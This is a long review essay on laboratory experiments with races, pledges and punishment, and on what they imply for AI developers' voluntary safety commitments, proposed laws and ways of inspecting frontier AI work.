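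Because every group could make pledges, these comparisons show when people keep them, but not how much they helped. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues that tested this. With a known threshold, non-binding pledges greatly increased the chance that groups of rich and poor players would avoid disaster. The rich players used them to signal that they would cover what the poor players could not afford.

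Reducing uncertainty about the threshold may not help a group at all until very little uncertainty remains. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range w chips wide, an expensive chip is worth 0.05 + 15/w euros to its giver, which exceeds the €1 cost only when w is less than about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges both narrower and wider than this. Hurlstone and colleagues report that no groups avoided disaster when the range was 20 or 30 chips wide, compared with 40% when it was 10 chips wide and 80% when the threshold was certain.

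Hurlstone and colleagues also tested whether giving groups better information about the threshold partway through the game would help them. Groups of six played for ten rounds, knowing at first only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, which did not help. Others learned that it was between $108 and $132, and they contributed more and were less likely to suffer the loss, though not reliably so.

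### Pledges that others review

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, countries set their own targets and submit to a review, but face no fine for missing their targets. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, simulated this with 195 students in groups of five. The threshold was again uncertain. Players chose a group target, made individual pledges and then contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, they also graded each other on the German school scale, from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"). The group saw each player's average grade, which did not affect anyone's earnings.

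The reviews raised targets and pledges more than contributions. Grading players before they contributed, or between the two stages, did not significantly change what they gave. When the grading came at the end, contributions were 19% higher, which lowered the average risk of disaster from 84% to 62%, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Players could no longer give more after a final grade, so any effect must have come from players expecting one. Among players who contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more received worse grades, so players had reason to expect a bad grade for breaking a promise.

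Disapproval seemed to work better in Ostrom's experiments, where people scolded each other face to face and had many more rounds to improve. In the review experiment, players received a grade halfway through and had only one decision left. By then, players who gave little had often discouraged the rest. The six least successful groups had an average of 1.7 members who gave five or fewer of their 20 chips in the first stage, while the eleven most successful groups had only one such member in total. Other players retaliated against these free riders by cutting their own contributions, which hurts everyone in the group.

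Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that governments should keep the reviews but add other measures. One option is to penalize countries that stay out of an agreement, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did by restricting trade with them. In the four-player contest above, the outsider earns 37.5 and would earn 20 by joining, so a trade penalty would have to be at least 17.5 to remove the gain from staying out.

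Such a penalty works only if enough others join and apply it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, argue that linking trade to a public good such as climate protection creates, at best, a coordination game, and that players may not settle on the better outcome. In their experiment, the link helped or hurt depending on how much players stood to gain from trade compared with the public good. If the link fails, players may lose the benefits of trade as well as those of the public good.

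### Punishment inside competing teams

Punishment can also make a race more wasteful if the people who apply it want more effort. Suppose two teams of four compete, and each member of the winning team receives 100. A selfish member weighs the cost of spending more against only their own share of the benefit, so in equilibrium each team spends 25 in total and each member expects to earn about 44. If each team acted as a single player, it would spend 100 in total, and each member would expect to earn only 25.

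In *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010) let teammates pay to reduce each other's earnings. In theory this should not affect spending on the contest, but teams that could punish their own members spent substantially more on fighting the other team. Private chat also raised spending in the team contests of Cason and colleagues, but uniting a team through punishment is even more expensive because members pay the fees and fines as well as the cost of the extra fighting.

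## Experiments framed as a race to develop AI

In the experiments described so far, players got ahead by spending money or buying weapons. A company developing a risky technology can also get ahead by taking less care, for example by skipping safety tests. Its product may then fail and do great harm to the company or to everyone else. Theorists have modeled this trade-off in AI development for about a decade, but experiments with people are still rare.

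### A race between safe and unsafe moves

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) recruited 471 people online and analyzed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules. Each participant played one race as a company competing with one anonymous rival. The instructions used the term "technological supremacy" and did not mention AI.

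In every round, both players choose between a Safe move, which takes them one step forward, and an Unsafe move, which takes them 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players get 50 each. Players also earn a few points in each round:

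| A player's own move and the rival's | Points for that round |
|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 1.0 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 0.6 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 2.4 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 2.0 |

Unsafe moves bring a risk of a setback, in which the player loses every point from the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player moved Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. In the 60% treatment, for example, a player who moved Unsafe in a third of the rounds would face a 20% risk. Only a player who wins or ties faces this risk, so a loser keeps the points from the individual rounds however often they moved Unsafe.

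In every treatment, the two players saw each other's moves, points, risk and position after each round, so monitoring was immediate and accurate. But they could not talk, make pledges or penalize each other. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend that policymakers improve transparency, coordination and commitments, but they leave tests of such measures to future experiments.

### When a safety pact would pay

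Two players who always move Safe tie, so over nine rounds each expects 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points. Two players who always move Unsafe also tie and would each have 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 points before any setback. The tie rule matters here. According to the paper's supplement, tied players each face the full risk of losing their half of the prize and their other points. If the maximum risk is p, each therefore expects 68 × (1 − p), and mutual safety pays both players more when

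59 > 68 × (1 − p), or p > 9/68 ≈ 13%

If tied players were exempt from setbacks, mutual Unsafe play would be worth 68 at any level of risk, and a safety pact would never leave players better off. The threshold depends little on the length of the race. The instructions mistakenly told players to expect ten rounds on average, which would put the threshold at about 14%.

The table gives each player's expected points over nine rounds. The last column shows how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

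| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against a rival who is always Safe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 56.4% |

When the maximum risk was 10%, players would have done slightly worse by agreeing to be safe, so their frequent Unsafe moves were not a failure to cooperate. In the other two treatments, such an agreement could have earned each player about 32 or 52 more points than an all-out race, depending on the treatment.

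If players had to choose Safe or Unsafe once for the whole race, both of these treatments would be stag hunts (a player who always plays Safe against an Unsafe rival earns only 5.4 points), and reassurance might be enough.

But players can also cheat in a single round, which makes a pact much harder to keep. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, one Unsafe move puts a player half a step ahead and creates a setback risk of 6.7%. If the rival keeps moving Safe, the cheater expects about 103 points, 44 more than from keeping the pact, and the rival gets 8.6. If detection were certain, a fine of about 44 points, or 88 pence, would remove the incentive to cheat.

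Retaliation is less effective here than in a contest with a new prize every round. Suppose both players move Safe for four rounds, then one moves Unsafe in the fifth. The race has a 20% chance of ending at once, before the rival can respond. Otherwise the rival can move Unsafe in round 6, but catches up only if the cheater returns to Safe. A cheater who returns to Safe for the rest of the race still expects about 64 points in the 60% treatment and 61 in the 90% treatment, compared with 59 for keeping the pact. A cheater who keeps moving Unsafe stays half a step ahead, since nobody can move faster than 1.5 steps. Even with perfect monitoring, players learn of the breach one round too late, as they could in the rocket game.

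### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected that players would move Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk would predict their moves. The results supported neither hypothesis. Players moved Unsafe about equally often at both levels of risk, and those who had chosen riskier gambles in an earlier task were no more likely to move Unsafe in the race.

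The researchers added the 10% treatment after the first results differed from their predictions. Players chose Unsafe more often in this treatment than in the other two, although one caption in the paper states the reverse. The evidence that lower risk caused the difference is weak. The p-values are just below 0.05, and the effect is not significant in regressions that control for players' backgrounds. The researchers also recruited for the three treatments at different times, and the mix of players differed. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% treatment, 23% in the 60% treatment and 43% in the 90% treatment.

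Losers can't suffer a setback, which may help explain why players took so many risks even at 90%. A player who moves Safe in the first round and Unsafe afterwards stays half a step behind a rival who always moves Unsafe. Over nine rounds, that player earns 16.6 points with no risk of a setback, while drawing level with the rival would be worth only 6.8. Unsafe moves also earn 1.4 points more than Safe moves in every round, whatever the rival does, so anyone who expects to lose has good reason to choose them.

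After their hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that players made from the second round on. The clearest pattern was that players tended to move Unsafe after their rival had done so. The coefficient in their fullest regression is 0.607 (p = 0.002), so a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise have moved Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time. Players in repeated prisoner's dilemmas often copy their partners in a similar way.

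The size of this effect depends on the statistical model. In the registered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe moves throughout the race, the coefficient is only 0.282 (p = 0.057), enough to raise a 50% chance of an Unsafe move to 57%. But this analysis may be too strict. The partners were strangers, so a pair may have favored Unsafe moves throughout partly because the two players kept copying each other.

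The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for each step a player is ahead is −0.296 (p = 0.048), or −0.238 (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out the player's first move. Both figures apply only when the two players have just moved Safe. Combining the coefficients gives the effect in the other cases:

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Change in the odds of an Unsafe move for each step ahead |
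|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

Players who had just moved Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if they were behind. Among players who had just moved Unsafe, those in the lead seemed more likely to do so again, perhaps because players who like taking risks tend to get ahead. A simpler regression that assumes position affects all players equally finds slightly more Unsafe moves among players who were ahead (0.106), though this is not significant at the usual level.

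Players who opened with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it again, with a coefficient of 0.291 (p < 0.05) that falls to 0.217 and becomes borderline significant in the fullest regression. Together, these factors explain only a small part of the variation in players' choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their coefficients do not show the causal effect of one round's move on the next, because each move depends on everything both players have done before. An experiment could test the effect of a rival's behavior directly by having a computer play a fixed sequence of moves, as Pilisuk did in his disarmament games.

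They also built a model in which players copy strategies that earn more. When players mostly do this, the model predicts almost constant Unsafe play at 10% and 60% and almost none at 90%. Real players showed no such drop. The model fits the data better when the researchers make players less responsive to higher earnings and let them change strategy at random more often. It therefore shows that copying a rival is a plausible strategy in this game, but does little to confirm why people copied.

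### Leaders and laggards in patent races

Patent-race experiments also test how people respond to falling behind, but players catch up by paying for more research and cannot choose to be reckless. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports 470 races among 94 people in Montreal, in which the first player to accumulate 16 points of knowledge won 20 units of experimental money. In each round, players could invest nothing, 1 point at a cost of 0.2 units, or 2 points at a cost of 0.8. If both players invested, each gained an extra point of knowledge from the other's work.

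Theory predicts a fierce race between players who are level and none at all once one player is two points ahead. From then on, the follower should give up and the leader should finish the job cheaply. Players who were level did invest the most, followed by leaders and then by followers. But many followers refused to give up:

| Points behind | Invested nothing | Invested 1 | Invested 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
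| 2 | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 3 | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| 4 | 53% | 16% | 31% |

Leaders responded in kind, making the larger investment 73% of the time when they were two points ahead. The extra investment was mostly wasted, since players who started ahead won about 95% of their races. In the longer races, pairs who started level lost 27% of what they could have earned together, compared with 20% when one player began two points ahead and 14% when one began four ahead. Theory predicts a 38% loss for pairs who start level and no loss in the other two cases.

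An earlier experiment, *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002), found a less orderly pattern when it tested a model in which research outcomes depend partly on luck. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and investment mostly did not respond to the gap between them as predicted. Luck may have given followers more reason to keep trying than in Montreal, where every investment produced a known amount of progress.

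These experiments suggest that the effect of falling behind depends on the cost of catching up. A follower in the Montreal races had to pay for every extra step and would probably lose the money. In the AI race, a follower earned more by moving Unsafe and risked a setback only if it caught up. Real developers who cut corners may also save money, but an accident could ruin them even if they were losing the race. A rule that made losers bear the cost of their own recklessness would change the incentives of the players Fernández Domingos and Han worry about.

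*The Evolution of Cooperation in Patent Races* (Silipo, 2005) came closer to testing a pact by letting rivals choose whether to do research together. In its model, firms that start level cooperate at first but break up in the last stage if they expect to compete seriously in the market afterwards. Firms never cooperate if one is more than one step ahead. Results from 86 experimental races broadly supported these predictions, though less clearly than the theory implied. Kassab and Xie report that players who started level were more likely to cooperate, and that partnerships broke up as the finishing line approached. The AI race game gives players a similar reason to cheat late. An Unsafe move in round 5 may decide the race before the rival can answer it, while one in round 1 leaves the rival at least four rounds to respond.

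### Two predictions about safety commitments

Two theoretical models consider what would happen if AI developers could commit to being careful. Both make predictions that experimenters could test with people.

In Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, developers can pledge to be safe before a race begins. The race resembles the later experiment, but players who move Unsafe also reach the finish in fewer rounds. If an Unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast as a Safe one, two Unsafe teams earn the prize 1.5 times as quickly. When the prize is large, mutual safety is then better for both only if

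1.5 × (1 − p) < 1, or p > 33%

where p is the chance that a disaster costs a team its winnings. Above about 78%, developers who learn by copying successful rivals become safe without any help. Between the two thresholds, they end up racing although they would do better to be safe. Below 33%, the faster race is better for the developers themselves, so a regulator who punishes every Unsafe move does harm. The regulator would need to know the risk in advance, which is difficult with a new technology.

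Han and colleagues suggest letting developers choose whether to pledge to act safely. A pledge takes effect only if both rivals make it. Only a player who pledges and then moves Unsafe can be punished, either by the rival or by an outside institution. In their model, this arrangement increases safety when the risk is moderate and preserves the benefits of speed when the risk is low.

The pledge system works partly because most players who are willing to pledge move Unsafe when the other side refuses, so a player who refuses usually has no careful rival to overtake. The punishment also slows the offender. In one example, it cuts an Unsafe player's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which is slower than a Safe player. It can therefore remove a cheater's lead, which a fine would leave intact.

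The prediction assumes that players notice a breach and that someone can slow the offender down. It also treats strategies as habits that spread through a large population. Real people may be less cooperative, like the players who voted down partial organizations or took revenge for fines. An experiment could add pledges and a speed penalty to the AI race game, then vary who applies the penalty and how often breaches go unnoticed.

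In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) ask whether one company's commitment could slow its rivals. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would harm every firm. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI, because dropping out would not protect them from a catastrophe caused by a rival.

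If one firm credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off, according to a description of the model by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work. The paper itself says that commitment devices can improve welfare "in some environments", so the prediction does not apply to every race.

The running contest is a race in which such a commitment would fail. Suppose one player publicly commits to spending x, and the rival then chooses the best reply. The committed player expects

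10√x − x

This is highest when x is 25, the amount both players would spend anyway. A player who commits to spending 20 instead of 25 gets very little in return, because the rival's best reply falls only from 25 to 24.7. In the AI race game, a one-sided promise to stay Safe would be worse still, since the rival could win with a single Unsafe move. Whether a firm gains from holding back first depends on how strongly its rivals respond, and existing experiments do not measure this for a race with a shared danger.

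A test would need a setback that wipes out both players' earnings, whichever player causes it. Some players could bind themselves to a limited number of Unsafe moves and announce this to their rivals, while others could only promise to hold back. Comparing the two groups would show whether rivals respond to a binding commitment or to a stated intention to hold back.

Players would also need to know how far ahead their rivals were. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on competition between AI developers, describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities.

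### Language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, also had large language models, the systems behind chatbots, play the AI race game. The table shows how often some of the models chose Unsafe in the first five rounds, compared with the people in the original experiment.

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
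| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average closely, but similar averages can come from very different patterns of play. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns. People's races included all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two, both of which began with Safe moves by both sides. A rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, while GPT-5-nano responded more to the gap between the players.

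Some models may not follow the game well enough for their moves to count as strategy. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that is not in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Its choices also changed with the story around the game. It never chose Unsafe when the story was a technology race, but did so up to a third of the time in other stories with identical rules. The stronger models may track the race much better, but a plausible series of moves is not enough to show that they do.

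Other experiments let language models exchange messages, usually in games simpler than a race. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), four models play a stag hunt, and each sends the others one word before choosing. If all four hunt the stag, each earns 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare, the hare hunters earn 3 and the stag hunters nothing. Hunting the stag is worthwhile if there is at least a 30% chance that the other three will all join in. A hare hunter gains nothing by misleading the others, as in the ordinary stag hunt in Manchester. The reported cooperation therefore doesn't show that messages would restrain models that could profit from breaking a promise.

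*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a setting closer to an arms race, in which each model represents a nation in a long relationship with another and can send a message of eight or nine words in every round. The models are warned that the other nation may not do what it says. According to the title, talk made play more stable, but that doesn't necessarily mean more restraint, since play is also stable when two rivals arm in every round.

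Messages can also reduce cooperation. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) tested GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral models that were instructed to take on different personalities. Communication had unpredictable effects. Structured messages tended to reduce cooperation in pairs that included a "selfish" personality, but the size and even the direction of the effect depended on the model.

Tests of enforceable contracts between language models in race games are harder to find than tests of messages. They would be useful because software can enforce a contract even when a model would otherwise break it.

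All of these results describe particular models under particular instructions, and Pham and colleagues explicitly limit their conclusions in this way. The results are poor evidence of how executives or governments would behave. The instructions often supply the motives that researchers try to discover in experiments with people. The stag hunt players, for instance, are told that their only objective is to maximize their own score. The results would be more directly relevant if companies or governments let AI agents negotiate for them, but those agents would have different instructions, and much more would be at stake than points in a game.

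## What the experiments imply for AI developers' safety commitments

Most players in these experiments decided alone and had little money at stake, and many were students. AI developers are large companies with experienced managers, and the winner of their race could make very large profits. Separate studies of groups, experts and high stakes suggest that informal talks would do less to help rival companies cooperate than they did for pairs of students.

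### Groups, experts and high stakes

Groups usually compete harder than individuals. Wildschut and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, pooled 130 comparisons of individuals and groups in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games. Psychologists call the difference the discontinuity effect and attribute it to fear and greed, since people trust another group less than another person and group members encourage each other to take more. The difference was larger when players could talk freely, when groups had to make joint decisions and when the two sides' interests clashed sharply. It was smaller when the opponent answered each move in kind, so the effect of a credible threat of retaliation may carry over to companies better than the effect of communication.

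Experienced leaders also reject offers that the selfish players of game theory would accept. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (LeVeck et al., 2014), 102 policy and business leaders played the ultimatum game and rejected low offers more often than students and the general public did. Executives too may therefore refuse a profitable settlement that they consider unfair. Higher stakes reduce rejections, however. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen et al., 2011), rejections almost disappeared in villages in northeast India when the sum was raised a thousandfold.

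People still cooperate when the stakes are high. In *Split or Steal?* (2012), van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler studied a British television show in which two contestants talked and then played a version of the prisoner's dilemma for more than $20,000 on average. About half of them cooperated. A later study of the same show, *Malleable Lies* (Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2019), found that contestants cooperated less often when their statements left room for reinterpretation. For example, a contestant who plans to steal might say that splitting is the right thing to do without promising to split.

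### What the laboratory leaves out

Safety commitments often leave room for dispute about whether a developer has kept them. A player in an experiment who agrees to spend 5 and spends 17 has plainly broken the agreement, but people can argue for months about whether a company's testing was "appropriate".

Developers also don't know the payoffs they face. In the AI race experiment, a safety pact was beneficial only above a certain level of risk, and nobody knows what that level is for the industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues that the right choices can make the risks very small (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this would take many years of slowdown. Such uncertainty can undermine promises, as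 it did in the Magdeburg climate experiment when players did not know the danger threshold.

Retaliation is hard to target when several companies are racing, because a developer that speeds up to punish one cheater also hurts every rival that kept its word. Detemple and Kosfeld found that larger groups also struggle to set up enforcement.

Unlike players in a laboratory, AI developers can lobby governments for new rules, so their safety pledges may be meant more for lawmakers than for rivals. Laboratory contests also have no customers, whereas competition between developers produces better and cheaper products, so not all of the developers' spending is waste.

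For these reasons, percentages from the laboratory should not be applied to AI companies. The experiments are more useful for suggesting questions to ask about a real commitment: what exactly it promises, who can see a breach and how soon, what a violator would lose, who has not joined, and whether the race will last long enough for retaliation to matter.

### Six commitments

The table applies most of these questions to three joint declarations, developers' own safety frameworks, a step Anthropic took alone in November 2026, and a law Amodei proposed that month.

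| Commitment | Main promise | Who could see a breach | Cost of a breach | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a risk framework and hold back models that exceed its limits | Anyone, if no framework appears; mostly insiders after that | Criticism | Developers that did not sign |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Auditors and directors | Criticism | Microsoft, Mistral and all Chinese developers |
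| Paris Call, November 2026 | Disclose risks, share news of incidents and be able to shut models down | Whistleblowers, and evaluators where developers admit them | Criticism | Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers |
| A developer's own framework | Stronger safeguards for more capable models | Staff and evaluators | Up to $1 million per violation in California | Every other developer |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November 2026 | No use of a new frontier model in capabilities research for 14 days | Staff and evaluators | Lost credibility | Every other developer |
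| Amodei's proposed US law | Mandatory testing, resident evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days | Government, licensed testers and evaluators | Blocked models, and lawsuits over harm | Developers abroad |

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and China's Zhipu. They promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would set its own threshold for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that threshold.

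Outsiders could easily check whether a company had published a framework. METR, which evaluates AI models, later counted 12 companies that had. Other promises were harder to judge. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had called the early version experimental, said it was keeping its commitments. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final framework and published one in August. Neither company faced a formal penalty.

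In September 2026, President Trump and six firms (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for four layers of protection: controls on each model, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors who receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

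The Paris Call sets out more specific duties but qualifies many of them. In the text published by the Dutch government (*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices. A developer could admit no new evaluators and still argue that it was complying. The promise to have a way of shutting a model down, even during training, is firmer. Signers also promise strict compliance with safety standards set or recognized by national authorities, so this promise will be only as strong as those standards. CeSIA, a French safety group, says the Call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

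The Dutch text lists nine governments and nine companies. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), a Turkish news report based on a Canadian statement, lists six governments and ten companies. It also says that others can still sign, which may explain the difference. Neither list includes the United States or China.

Apart from being public, these declarations are much like cheap talk. The Accord's audits add a form of review, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's pledge-and-review experiment, review raised players' pledges more than their contributions. But those players had at most one decision left after a bad grade, while a board can act on a critical audit for years. Whether the audits work will depend on how directors respond to critical findings and whether anyone outside the company learns of them.

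### Promises that a developer can rewrite

A developer's own framework is usually more precise than a joint declaration, but the developer can change it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote that policy to separate the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt.

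There is a reasonable case for such clauses, because a player who holds back alone in the running contest does badly. A promise to hold back only as long as the rival does is therefore much safer than an unconditional one. The grim trigger works on the same principle. But a player who resumes the race in a contest harms only the rival, while a developer that drops its safeguards also endangers the public.

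The clauses also leave each developer to judge whether a rival has weakened its safeguards. Developers see little of each other's internal work, so two careful companies could each wrongly conclude that the other had lowered its standards, and both lower their own. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts first should prevent some of these mistakes, much as waiting for a second bad report did for players in noisy games.

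California has made these promises partly enforceable. SB 53, a 2025 state law, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may still change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons. The penalty is also small for such large companies. Basu describes a leaked Anthropic prospectus that laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. If breaking a promise raised the value of a company that size by only 0.1%, or $2 billion, the fine would have to be 2,000 times California's maximum to remove the gain, even if detection were certain. Bad publicity and lawsuits could also cost the company a lot, but nobody can say how much in advance.

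### A delay that one company chose alone

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that describes the delay as very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and says that no safety incident or security breach prompted it.

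Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This is the most precise promise in the table, and evaluators inside the company could check it. But Anthropic calls it an experiment, which makes it easy to drop. Häggström (2026) calls the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

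Forecasts support the view that the direct effect is small. Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, since other research continues. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up while AI was automating AI research. Lifland predicts that it would then delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both forecasts come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

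A delay like this could matter more by influencing rivals, but the laboratory evidence on that is mixed. In the running contest, a rival hardly responds when one player commits to spending less. But Pilisuk's disarmament players responded well to a long series of conciliatory moves, and in Lacomba and colleagues' game, peace sometimes followed a round in which one player spent nothing on fighting. These results suggest that a single delay is unlikely to slow the race and that a consistent policy has a better chance.

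Amodei expects rivals to respond for a different reason, which is that job candidates and customers prefer the more careful company, so its competitors copy the practices that attract them. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and it would work like the contracts that pay a player for restraint. As evidence, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice persuaded them to join, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit, giving rivals a false impression of its importance.

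Amodei also acknowledges a tension in this strategy, because a company influences the others most when it leads, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz adds that copying the leader's standards doesn't help enough if those standards are too low.

### What a law would change

Amodei's proposed law would make most of these voluntary steps mandatory. Lifland quotes its main provisions. A company would have to assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and it would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a company from training, releasing or internally using a model that posed an unacceptable risk. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, states could go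 further in most areas, and obeying the law would not protect a company from liability for harm.

The power to block an AI model could remove a cheater's lead, which a fine would leave in place. Blocking resembles the speed penalty in the model by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues. A company could still gain from a breach that inspectors discovered late, because it would already have learned from the forbidden work.

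The proposal also includes a speed limit, under which a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers could keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly weaker.

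Much would depend on how the law defined a significantly better model. Lifland's estimate assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. If it applied only to large ones, a company could train a series of slightly better models and never wait. What counts as an "unacceptable" risk is also open to dispute. Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable, but would rather leave them to the government than to the companies.

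### What inspectors could observe

Any limit on the race needs someone to check it, and proposals differ in what they would let inspectors see. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes monitoring AI chips to catch large forbidden training runs without revealing a developer's model or data. Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would later examine some of the chips and check that the records accounted for the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock. But inspectors would learn little about better algorithms, or about what a company's researchers do with a finished model.

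Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, which includes safety. Regulators could then cap the share used for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. An auditor would probably find it easier to measure how much the chips are used than to classify the work, because an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, could count as either safety or capabilities research.

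Resident evaluators could investigate such cases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment on pace and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could read internal documents, examine how a company trains its models and notice when staff ignore a rule. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and it has since begun working with them.

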